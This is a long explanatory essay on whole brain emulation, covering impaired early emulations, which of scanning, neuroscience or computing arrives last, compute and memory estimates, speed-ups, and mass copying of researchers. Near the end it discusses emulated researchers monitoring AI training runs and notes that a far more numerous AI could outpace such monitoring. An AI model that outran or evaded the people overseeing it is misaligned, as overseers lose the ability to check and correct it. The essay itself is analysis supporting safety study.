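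However, living brains adjust to damage through slow changes in their synapses that present models mostly lack, and the fly model reproduces only simple responses to taste and touch, so neither shows that a slightly inaccurate model of a human brain could reason for an hour. Over some range of accuracy, an emulation would probably be recognisably human but unfit for work, though nobody yet knows how wide that range is.

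The range of accuracy over which emulations would be impaired also matters less than how long developers would take to cross it. If the fault was in the equations for one type of synapse, developers could correct them and rerun the emulation from the same scan, so a confused emulation might become competent within a day. If the scan itself had lost information, they would have to prepare, slice and scan another brain, which by the memo's estimate takes months. The impaired stage could therefore last years if the scans were bad, or hardly any time if one software error was the last obstacle.

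### Why a mouse earns no wage

Even if scientific progress toward human emulation turned out to be gradual, the economic threshold would remain. A faithful mouse emulation would be a major scientific achievement, and drug companies and neuroscientists might pay well to experiment on it, but it could not do a researcher's job. Neither could 1,200 mouse emulations working together, although they would have about as many neurons as one human emulation.

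The field might therefore advance steadily for 30 years, as measured by neurons emulated or by accuracy. The potential earnings of emulations would stay at zero for nearly all of that time, then jump to a skilled adult's wage multiplied by the number of copies the available computers could run.

An emulation must be cheap enough as well as competent. Hanson wrote in 2008 that an emulation that cost more than any human wage, after adjusting for its speed, would have little direct value, while exclusive rights to one that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. He expected a project to start selling when its costs fell well below the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Regulators would then have to approve the product, customers accept it and firms reorganise around it, all of which might take months or years.

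The order in which emulations meet these two conditions matters a lot. If the first competent emulation cost $1 million a year to run, it could replace a few very highly paid specialists, and most people would notice nothing until the price had fallen a long way. If it cost $10,000 a year, it would immediately undercut most office workers in rich countries. The science leading up to it could be the same in both cases. Miller's scenario is the expensive one, and it includes years of warning because the price takes time to fall.

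Impaired emulations might make the economic transition more gradual if they could do some paid work. An emulation that formed no lasting memories could perhaps complete a short task, and its owner could then restore it to its starting state for the next one. At first it would be far too expensive for such work. If capable AI already existed, as now seems likely, the emulation would have to be cheaper than the AI, not just cheaper than a human employee. The arrival of emulations would then be less abrupt for the economy, but only because AI had already changed it.

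### Partial results and brain-inspired AI

A long run of partial successes could help another form of AI arrive before full emulation. Bostrom thought that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a distorted human mind. If an emulation project worked out how the cortex learns, AI developers could build that principle into a machine of their own design and ignore the rest of the biology. He considered this route undesirable because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

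The argument for a slower transition assumes that it would start at human level, because an emulation copies a human brain. That premise would fail if AI developers used partial emulations to build neuromorphic systems, which have no such template. A longer period in which researchers could emulate parts of a brain but not a whole person would therefore give the public more warning, but it would also make a human-level start less likely by giving AI developers more time to use the parts.

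The boundary between emulation and trained AI could blur even inside an emulation project. Brunton's walking fly shows that machine learning can produce convincing behaviour from the wrong brain. A team whose human emulation kept failing might likewise train the faulty parts until the system performed well. The system might then be very capable, but its abilities would partly reflect the training, and the team could no longer assume that it had the limits or motives of the person scanned.

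How much this research would help AI development depends on what researchers learned first. AI developers have made enormous progress without a wiring diagram of the brain, and Schons stresses that the neural networks behind current language models have very little in common with brain tissue. The rules by which brains learn would probably be more valuable to AI developers than a wiring diagram, and an emulation also needs those rules before it can do sustained work. The most useful discovery for emulation may therefore also be the one most likely to help AI development, unless AI is by then too advanced to gain much from it.

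### Objections to running damaged people

Engineers usually improve a machine by building, testing and discarding flawed versions, but each flawed version of a human emulation might be a person.

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) begins with animals and proposes judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with the real one. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that because nobody can easily prove whether software suffers, researchers should assume that an emulated mouse may feel what a real mouse feels. They could give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Either precaution would make the emulation less faithful, so researchers would learn less from it about emulating a human.

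Human emulation raises harder ethical problems. Sandberg likened destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. He added that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". It might be unethical to switch them off, and he was unsure whether it would be acceptable to store them and try to make a better version. Carboncopies also lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing a successful one. A passage quoted in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* adds that early artificial minds would experience their own deficits and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

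A duty of care could be extremely expensive. The 2026 memo puts the running cost of an early emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so running one damaged emulation for a year would cost about $175 million to $700 million. Pausing it would cost almost nothing. Sandberg observed that death is bad partly because it is irreversible, whereas an operator can stop an emulation and later restore it. Researchers might therefore pause a damaged emulation and promise to revive it once they knew how to repair it. That would answer part of the objection, but not the complaint that they had created a suffering person to find out what was wrong.

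If regulators rejected this compromise and banned impaired human emulations, law-abiding laboratories would have to perfect their methods on animals and small pieces of human tissue. They would run a whole human brain only when they were confident it would work. The public would then see no slow, confused emulations before the first competent one, and laboratories that ignored the ban would have a strong reason to hide theirs. The ban might be justified to protect the emulations, but it would make their arrival more sudden for the public.

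## Computing power, scanning or neuroscience: which arrives last

An emulation works only once scanning, neuroscience and computing power are all ready. If computing power comes last, the first emulation will be slow and expensive, and the number of emulations will grow only as hardware improves. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the owners of the first emulation could run many copies at once. The longer the gap between having enough computing power and having the first emulation, the larger the initial shock.

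### Hanson's ranking

Hanson wrote the blog post *Bad Emulation Advance* just after IBM researchers had simulated a billion neurons on a supercomputer, at a hundredth of real speed. He wanted computing power to arrive last. It improves steadily and many competing firms sell it, so no team would have much better access than the rest. Emulations would then start out expensive and take over jobs slowly as their costs fell.

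He was less happy for scanning to come last. Scanners also improve fairly steadily, but the industry is small, so one surprise investment could upset expectations. A single successful scan would also give its owners a person they could copy billions of times. By the time anyone scanned a hundredth person, copies of the first few might already fill most economic niches.

Hanson thought neuroscience would be the worst of the three to arrive last, because a sudden insight into how cells work could complete an emulation without warning. He feared this would create large inequalities in economic and military power. He therefore complained that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding brain-like chips, since better hardware makes computing power less likely to arrive last.

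Current estimates support his point about lumpiness. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI strategy calculates that scanning one human brain by electron microscopy would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might need only 16,000 microscope-years, if engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the best tissue preparation. A team with 16,000 such microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers would finish scanning its first brain in a year and its second a year later, and until then every emulation in the world might be a copy of one person.

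A reader of the post asked why anyone would need to scan an adult once neuroscientists understood the brain that well, since they could run the model as a baby and let it grow up. This would make the transition less sudden, because at real speed an emulated baby would take about two decades to become a skilled adult. But the model would have to learn and develop, and learning and development are the parts of neuroscience furthest from completion.

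### Why an earlier emulation might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that the danger probably depends on the order of the research. They judged it generally safer for emulation to happen sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. If they are right, funding scanning and neuroscience reduces the danger, while funding faster chips increases it. But an earlier emulation would leave governments fewer years to prepare laws for it.

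They made a weaker claim about the other two technologies. They suggested that it may be safer if laboratories scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. A laboratory that already had scans of 10,000 people when its model first worked could run 10,000 different people instead of 10,000 copies of one, so no single person's aims would dominate.

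This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's ranking. If scans accumulate before neuroscientists know how to emulate a brain, the last step is the sudden insight that he feared most. A store of scans makes it less likely that one person's copies will fill the world, but it also makes it possible for many emulations to start running overnight. How much either effect matters depends on the amount of spare computing power, since a laboratory that could run only five emulations would gain little from 10,000 scans.

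The scans would also be difficult to store. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of one human brain would fill 128 to 180 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), even at a fairly coarse resolution of 25 nanometres. The memo's estimate for the wiring alone is about two petabytes, less than a fifty-thousandth of that. But a laboratory that did not yet understand the brain wouldn't know which details it could safely delete.

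Eckersley and Sandberg also tied the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. According to a forum post titled *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one of their scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins". Theft would enormously enlarge the overhang for a small group, which could run copies on everyone else's machines whatever its own budget.

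They tentatively favoured open research over secrecy. They thought openness would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers that ran it, but might make it more dangerous otherwise.

### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put rough probabilities on which technology would come last. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times over and counts how often each outcome occurs. In his model, emulation arrives once four conditions hold:

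1. Computers are powerful enough to simulate a brain in the necessary detail.
2. Some project has the money to buy enough of that computing power.
3. A scanner can capture at least one human brain in that detail.
4. Neuroscientists understand enough to turn the scan into a working model.

The program generated 100,000 scenarios. For each, it randomly chose a level of detail for the emulation, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It projected computing power using S-shaped curves fitted to past data, on the assumption that physical limits will eventually slow progress. Serious work on scanning began at a random date within 30 years and took about ten more years to succeed, with a standard deviation of ten. Neuroscience started at the same date, but the time it took had a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg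 thought its progress was the hardest to estimate.

Among scenarios in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. Computing power was the last to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Which of the three arrives last affects how much warning people get, a view that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* also attributes to Bostrom. If computing power comes last, researchers can emulate small animals for years before anyone can afford to emulate a human. Sandberg warned that if neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough might follow a long period without visible progress, after society has stopped paying attention.

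Sandberg measured the overhang by "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the technology arrived. He assumed that emulations could compete with human workers once $1 million could run roughly one of them. If computing power arrives last, overshoot can't exceed 1, and it is only 0.001 if the first emulation uses up a project's entire $1 billion budget.

No such ceiling applies when scanning or neuroscience comes last. The densest cluster of scenarios still had an overshoot below 1,000, but a quarter of scenarios reached several billion and a tenth reached 10^16. At that level, $1 million would be enough to run more than a million emulations for every person now alive. Such extremes occur when the brain turns out to be simpler than expected and the key insight comes long after computers are powerful enough. Sandberg did not know how much weight to give them.

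The results depend heavily on the curve for computing power. He repeated the exercise with an older set of data, and then with steady exponential growth in place of the S-shaped curve.

| Assumption about computing power | Median arrival | Computing last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
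| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Usually | Seldom | Seldom |

The exponential version gives a late date because it follows the slow long-run trend in computing instead of the faster growth after 2000. Its overshoots are generally mild, so two reasonable ways of extending past trends lead to different conclusions about whether a large overhang is likely or rare. Sandberg called his inputs "the author's own guesses", and his percentages deserve no more confidence than guesses do. His analysis of overshoot is more likely to hold up, because it shows that a large overhang requires computing power to be ready early.

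### What one emulation would need today

The 2026 memo allows a check on whether computing power is still missing. Its author posts on the discussion forum LessWrong as djbinder, according to the news aggregator Pulse Augur, and used Anthropic's AI model Claude for the detailed calculations, which the memo describes as rough. They start from a brain model that Zanichelli and colleagues had analysed, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. The accounting, for an emulation running at real speed, goes as follows:

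1. **Operations.** The program updates 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. This takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations of the right kind, so the work would occupy about 209,000 chips.
2. **Data traffic.** The chips would also have to read every synapse's data from memory 10,000 times a second, or 27 exabytes a second in all. They can't fetch data that quickly, so the requirement rises to between 400,000 and one million chips.
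3. **Idle synapses.** Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of those synapse updates change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it would do the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficiently. Less precise arithmetic would double the speed again.
4. **Learning.** The original model can't form lasting memories. Adding the slower changes in synapses roughly doubles both the computation and the data kept for each synapse.
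5. **Memory.** The calculations now need only about 5,000 chips. But the data for every synapse must stay in memory even while the synapse is idle, and it comes to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the data takes about 40,000 chips.

Such a machine would need most of its chips for their memory and would leave their processors largely unused. The memo's lower figures of 20,000 and 10,000 chips depend on deleting the weakest synapses to shrink the data to two petabytes and one petabyte, respectively. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work after that. Using chips with more memory would be safer, since doubling the memory on each chip would halve the number needed.

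At $2 per chip per hour, the 20,000 chips in the central estimate cost $40,000 an hour, compared with the memo's figure of $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker.

Zanichelli and colleagues had been more optimistic about the hardware, based on a simpler comparison. They compared their model's needs with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, whose theoretical peak exceeds 10^20 operations a second. According to the memo, this peak depends on circuits designed for multiplying dense tables of numbers, and brain simulation can't use those circuits. Without them, the cluster manages about 6.7 × 10^18, half of what the unimproved model needs. With the memo's improvements, Colossus could hold between two and ten emulations. Either way, a single company already owns roughly enough hardware for one emulation.

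That conclusion depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite earlier estimates for a human brain that range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, and stress that the question is unresolved. Their own model omits glial cells, which surround and support neurons, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits. At the top of the range, one emulation would need more than a trillion times the processing in the memo's improved version, and sufficient computing power would arrive long after scanning and neuroscience were ready.

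If the memo's level of detail is sufficient, computers that can run one emulation already exist, but the necessary scans and models of the human brain do not. Computing power can then no longer be the last of the three to arrive, which is the order Hanson prefers. It could still come last in an economic sense if it remains too expensive for emulations to compete with people.

If the hourly cost halved every two years from 2026, it would take about 15 years to fall from $40,000 to $200. An emulation finished in 2035 would still cost more than $1,500 an hour and would spread slowly as prices fell. One finished in 2047, near Schons's optimistic date, would cost less than $50 an hour and could undercut skilled workers immediately.

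### How many copies could run on arrival

The number of copies that could run at once is a simple ratio:

copies = (chips in the world × share available for emulations) / chips per emulation

The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. A delay in scanning or neuroscience multiplies the number of possible copies by 2^(delay / doubling time).

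In the memo's forecast, the stock reaches 100 million a year later, which would mean doubling in about nine months. If growth continued at that rate and scanning was ready five years after computing power, the stock would double about 6.7 times (60 / 9) in between, and 2^6.7 is about 100. About 100 times as many copies could therefore run when emulation arrived as when the computers were first ready. Starting from the end of 2026, the number that could run would rise from 2,000 to about 200,000.

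The result is very sensitive to both numbers in the exponent.

| Doubling time | Two-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 18 months | 2.5 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 6 times | 32 times |

An energy shortage could lengthen the doubling time. Many of Sandberg's scenarios needed far more power per emulation than a living brain uses, and some needed more than the world's electricity production.

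Memory would also limit the growth in the number of emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing power has historically tripled every two years, while memory has improved by a factor of only 1.6 over the same period. If memory per chip followed that trend, five years would bring about 16 times the processing per chip but only about three times the memory. A hundredfold rise in total processing would then require about six times as many chips, which together would have about 20 times as much memory, so only about 20 times as many emulations could run.

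Each emulation could remain expensive even when the world has enough computing power to run many of them, because much of the growth in computing comes from companies buying more chips. If a hundredfold increase came from ten times as many chips, each with ten times the computing power for the same price, the cost of an emulation would fall only tenfold, from $40,000 an hour to $4,000. The world could then run 200,000 emulations, but few employers would want one at 20 times the cost of a skilled person. More efficient software could close that gap after the first successful emulation, and the copies already running might help to write it.

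The chips would already be in use, because companies buy them to run AI, and an emulation's owner would have to outbid those companies for every hour. The memo describes even 1% of the world's AI chips as a generous share for emulations, which would cut the 200,000 copies to 2,000. A government that wanted emulations for military or political reasons could ignore the price and take a much larger share, so the largest initial populations are more likely to come from a state that already controls many data centres than from a company selling labour.

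## Running emulations faster than real time

An owner with spare computing power can run one emulation faster instead of running more emulations. The program stays the same. It advances the modelled brain in small steps, each covering perhaps 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so a computer has to complete 10,000 steps a second to keep up with a living brain. A computer that completed 10 million steps a second would give the emulation 1,000 seconds of experience for every second of real time. The emulation would have the same memories and talents as at real speed, and would reach the same conclusions sooner.

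Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, he wrote, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he thought it might cope by having a tiny body or living in virtual surroundings.

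Not everyone would call a sped-up emulation superintelligent. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as independent, so an emulated accountant would remain at human level even at a million times human speed. The dispute is about words, but an emulation no cleverer than its template could still do a century's work in a month, so starting at human level guarantees little about how much it can do.

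### Neurons and electronics

Electronics are much faster than brain tissue. The economist's book-length account of a world run by emulations, Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, includes a chapter, *Scales*, that estimates how much faster an emulation could run. It makes two comparisons:

- **Sending signals.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster.
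- **Deciding whether to fire.** A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits can switch about 10 billion times in that period. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to work out one neuron's response, it would run a million times faster than the neuron.

Hanson thinks emulations could feasibly run at least a million times faster than real time, if energy and cooling are cheap enough for owners to use such fast circuits.

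The second comparison assumes the figure of 10,000 cycles. It also requires separate circuits for every neuron, all working at once, whereas present chips each work through millions of neurons. The first comparison assumes a computer no larger than a brain. If the computer were 100 metres across, a signal at half the speed of light would cross it in about 0.7 microseconds, while the fastest nerve fibres take about 1,250 microseconds to carry a signal across 15 centimetres of brain. The advantage would then be a factor of about 2,000 instead of a million. A millionfold speed-up would therefore need extremely compact hardware as well as fast circuits.

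### What speed would cost

The brain does a huge number of slow operations in parallel. A computer can do them one after another on a few fast processors, or spread them over many processors and finish sooner. Hanson therefore expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. Beyond that range, each further gain would cost more than the last, up to a maximum speed that more spending could not raise.

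Memory complicates this rule. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same amount of memory. The cost of an hour of the emulation's experience is therefore approximately:

cost per subjective hour = M / N + P

Here M is the cost of holding the brain's data in memory for one hour of clock time, N is the speed-up factor, and P is the cost of processing for one subjective hour. If most of the cost is processing, a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, as Hanson assumes, but if most of it is memory, running faster makes each subjective hour cheaper.

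In the 2026 memo's accounting, memory is the main hardware requirement, so the processors would have capacity to spare and the owner could run the emulation a few times faster at little extra cost. Early owners would have good reason to run each emulation as fast as its chips allowed before paying for a second one.

### Why Hanson expects a factor of about 1,000

*Variations*, another chapter of *The Age of Em*, describes how speeds might change over time. The first emulations run near human speed. Soon most move to a common speed somewhere between 250 and 4,000 times human speed, and later they slow down a little as their cities grow.

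Distance is one reason emulations don't run faster. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back. At 1,000 times human speed, this feels like a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a natural conversation in virtual reality. At a million times human speed, only minds within 15 metres of each other could talk with a delay that short.

Hanson expects the economy to double about every month. If emulations ran much slower than 1,000 times human speed, their skills would go out of date before their careers ended. At that speed, a month contains 83 subjective years, enough for a whole career.

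Speed would also vary by occupation. Managers would run fast because one fast emulation can coordinate tasks that would otherwise require several people to keep consulting one another. Programmers would too, and a very fast one might spend a subjective lifetime writing a single piece of software. Hanson adds that faster emulations would hear news first and could more easily coordinate against slower rivals.

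Almost all emulations would run faster than ordinary people. A typical one would experience about 2.7 years in a single calendar day, and Hanson expects the whole era to last only a calendar year or two. He also assumes that nobody can improve the emulated minds much beyond a limited set of tweaks. His scenario therefore starts with human-level minds but lacks the extra calendar time that such a start is supposed to provide. The short duration is the weakest part of the forecast, since he infers it partly from a pattern in only three earlier eras (foraging, farming and industry).

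Hanson doesn't think speed alone would increase economic growth much. If costs are proportional to speed, the computers that run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 at human speed and produce the same total hours of thought. Speed matters most for work that people cannot easily divide. In her notes on Bostrom's chapter, included in *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Ten people searching together would find it only a bit sooner than one person, but one person thinking ten times as fast would find it in about a tenth of the time.

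### The limit on present computers

The memo's limit of about five times real time is far below Hanson's typical figure. It follows from the assumption that every chip must finish one step, exchange signals with the others and only then begin the next. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds, the time available for each is:

time per step = 100 / N microseconds

In the memo's central case, 20,000 chips hold about 4.3 million neurons each, and a chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its neurons. At five times real time, each simulation step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for exchanging signals and updating synapses. At ten times, each step must finish in 10 microseconds, so the chips can't finish updating the neurons. At 100 times, each step must finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

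The 11 microseconds would shrink if the owner spread the neurons over more chips. The memo leaves this out because it would raise the price, but a government might pay it. The network is harder to speed up. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with more than 13 million processor cores, takes 1.07 microseconds to pass a message over a single link.

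Their work also shows that the network limit is less strict than the memo assumes. Signals in a brain take time to arrive, and in their simulation the average signal was due about 76 steps after a neuron sent it. The program can use that time to group signals and forward them while the processors do other work. If each step covered 0.1 milliseconds, the average signal would have about 76 microseconds to arrive even at 100 times real time. Only signals due at the next step would have to arrive within one microsecond, and a careful design could keep many of the neurons that exchange them on the same chip.

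Five times real time is therefore a reasonable estimate for an emulation running on just enough chips to hold it. With ten times as many chips, it might run at a few tens of times real time. Nobody has tested this, because no simulation on the scale of the human brain has come close to real time at the level of detail specified in the memo.

### How fast simulations run now

The 2024 simulation at Fudan University had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran 120 times slower than real time. Feng and colleagues simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's computers. When they spread a model of fixed size over more computers, it sped up almost in proportion, with 94% efficiency. This supports Hanson's rule over the range they tried.

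Biological detail slows simulations down. A team using Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, modelled the whole cortex of a mouse with much more realistic neurons. The model needed 145,728 computers for 9 million neurons, or about 62 per computer, whereas Feng and colleagues put about 4.7 million simpler neurons on each computer.

Small networks already run much faster than real time. The usual test is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record of 22.7 times real time and compared it with the best earlier results on other hardware.

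| Hardware | Year | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine designed for brain models | 2019 | 1 |
| Conventional server processors | 2022 | 1.9 |
| One consumer graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 |
| 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20 |
| One newer reprogrammable chip | 2024 | 1.3 |
| Four Graphcore AI chips | 2026 | 22.7 |

A human brain has more than a million times as many neurons as this test model, whose neurons are also about as simple as modellers make them. When the team doubled the number of Graphcore chips from four to eight, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time, because each chip had so little computing to do that the extra communication took more time than the extra chips saved. LineShine avoided this problem because each of its computers had millions of neurons to update. But making a whole brain run very fast would require giving each chip a smaller and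 smaller share of the work, which would eventually cause the same problem.

### Purpose-built chips

The Graphcore chips are fast because each core has its own memory next to it. In most computers, processors spend much of a brain simulation waiting for data from separate memory chips. But memory on the processor takes up a lot of space, so the hardware currently best suited to speed is also the least suited to holding a whole brain. The test model needed at least four chips to hold its 300 million synapses. At that density, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill more than two million chips, compared with the 20,000 in the memo's central estimate.

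Neuromorphic chips, which imitate how neurons send signals, avoid some of the waste by computing only when a neuron fires. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a fruit fly brain model that ran 3 to 350 times faster on Intel's neuromorphic chip than on a conventional simulator. These figures don't show how the model's speed compares with that of a living fly's brain. The largest gains came when few neurons were active, which is encouraging for emulating the human cortex, where neurons fire only a few times a second.

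These chips can be inflexible, however. SpiNNaker's designers built it for steps of one millisecond. When modellers used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it at first ran the test model 20 times slower than real time, and it reached real time only after they rearranged the work for that model. BrainScaleS-2, which represents neurons with analogue circuits, has 131,072 synapses on each chip. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that even the small test model would need over 2,000 such chips, and a human brain would need about 1.3 billion. The builders of the first emulations will also want to keep correcting their equations, which is difficult if they are built into the circuits.

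Researchers have reason to keep trying for faster simulations, because learning takes hours or days and modellers need to repeat their experiments many times. Schöfmann and colleagues describe 100 times real time as the field's ambition, and *Constructive community race* (2025), on the competition to run the test model faster, cites a network design intended to reach it. A human emulation in the late 2040s could benefit from 20 years of such work. The memo's limit is therefore a poor guide to the speed of an emulation that arrives that late, though no one has yet demonstrated anything near Hanson's factor of 1,000 at the scale of a human brain.

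*Variations* gives a reason to expect better hardware to increase the number of emulations more than the speed of each one. Hanson thinks the cost of parallel computing will keep falling faster than the cost of serial computing.

### Work that faster thinking cannot hurry

A fast mind still has to wait for slow things. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the equivalent problem for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. The rule that bears his name, which Industrial Logic sets out for teams of programmers, also applies to emulations:

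overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

If 80% of a project's time is thinking, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed finishes the project about five times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. An emulation at five times human speed already finishes it 2.8 times faster, so going from 5 to 1,000 times human speed doesn't quite double the project's pace.

The shares in the following table are illustrations, not measurements.

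| Type of work | Share that is thinking | Pace at 5 times speed | Pace at 1,000 times speed | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| Software | 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Laboratory biology | 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Emulated mathematicians would gain the most from running faster because they can do most of their work in their heads, but even they would have to wait for long computer calculations.

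An emulated programmer running at 1,000 times human speed would still have to wait for code to compile and tests to run, and a ten-minute set of tests would seem to last a week. Hanson expects programmers to respond by using programs that can spread their work over many processors instead of software that has to run its steps in sequence.

Emulated biologists would gain very little from running faster unless they changed their methods. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, which would be 83 to 250 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,000 times real time. Its owner could pause it while it waited, so the delay need not be expensive, but the result would not arrive any sooner. Neuroscientists need this kind of experiment to learn how synapses change, so fast emulations might be slow to correct faults in the brain models they run on.

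The formula assumes that researchers keep using today's methods. With centuries to think between experiments, they would choose their experiments much more carefully, run more of them in parallel, and replace some with calculation. A project that was 30% thinking might become 80% thinking. The formula therefore probably understates what emulations could achieve with methods suited to them.

It also weakens an old argument for runaway growth in speed. Chalmers traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the next takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., never exceeds four years, so speed would become infinite within that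 time.

Chalmers notes that physical limits rule out infinite speed and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument. Manufacturing would slow the process well before it reached those limits. If a fifth of each two-year cycle were spent making and testing chips, no doubling could take less than about five months. Computers would still improve several times faster than they do now, but each doubling would take months instead of seconds.

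### Whether speed would give people time for safety

Salamon and Shulman find that a four-year lead at 1,000 times human speed would provide 4,000 subjective years of thought, but years of thought are not the same as years of progress. If safety research is 80% thinking, the formula makes that lead worth about 20 years of ordinary progress, or about 11 at the memo's limit of five times real time. By the same formula, Bostrom's example of a six-month lead at a speed-up factor of 100,000 would be worth two and a half years.

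The four-year lead is worth much more if safety is mainly a problem of theory. If 99% of the work is thinking, the lead would be worth about 360 years. If researchers must instead build AI systems, train them and observe what they do, much of the work will go only as fast as the computers involved. The argument is therefore stronger for people who think a mathematical proof could make AI safe than for those who think safety depends on repeated testing.

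The researchers would also have to remain productive. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience and to stop being competitive after a few subjective centuries, so a programme lasting 4,000 years would need a long succession of researchers. The project could restart copies saved when the researchers were younger, but each copy would have to learn what its predecessors had discovered.

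Fast emulations could use the same 4,000 years to design more powerful AI instead of working on safety, and a project that feared its rivals would be tempted to let them. Speed gives the leading project more options for using its lead, but it doesn't slow the rivals. If they stole the emulation files, they would have the same speed as soon as they had the computers.

Salamon also argues that computers would seem slower to faster minds. She cites Yudkowsky's joke, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. She suggests that this decline would stop for emulations that sped up along with their computers. At 1,000 times human speed, 18 months would last 1,500 subjective years. A week-long AI training run would last 19 subjective years, which would give the emulations plenty of time to examine the system and stop it if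 something looked wrong.

This works only if hardware keeps improving at its old rate in calendar time. If emulations take over chip design, the rate may instead stay constant in their subjective time, as Yudkowsky assumed in 1996. An emulated researcher would then see computers improve about as quickly as a human researcher does today, while biological humans would see them improve far faster. Slow manufacturing would make the real outcome fall between these two cases, so emulations would probably gain some of the benefit that Salamon describes, but everyone else would have less time than before.

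An emulation monitoring an AI also has to be faster than the AI. Both would run on the same generation of chips, and the AI would probably use them much more efficiently. An emulation running at five times human speed might examine a training run more thoroughly than a person could. But the same number of chips could run a thousand or more AI systems, and the emulation could not read everything they produced in the same time.

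## Copying the best researchers

The owner of an emulation can run many copies of it instead of running one faster. Ten thousand copies of one outstanding researcher might do work far beyond what any existing laboratory can do, which would make them a collective superintelligence. How much this would speed up research depends on how well the work can be divided among copies who all began as the same person.

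### From one expert to a workforce

Employers today compete for a few outstanding researchers, and most have to hire someone else. An emulation company would need only one such researcher to agree to a scan. It could train one copy in a field, save the result, and run as many duplicates as its computers could support. If the training took ten years and the company ran a million duplicates, it would come to about five minutes of training per duplicate.

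The training could also improve by trial and error. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods and testing them all. The best performers would become the starting point for the next round, and the operators would delete the rest to free the computers they ran on.

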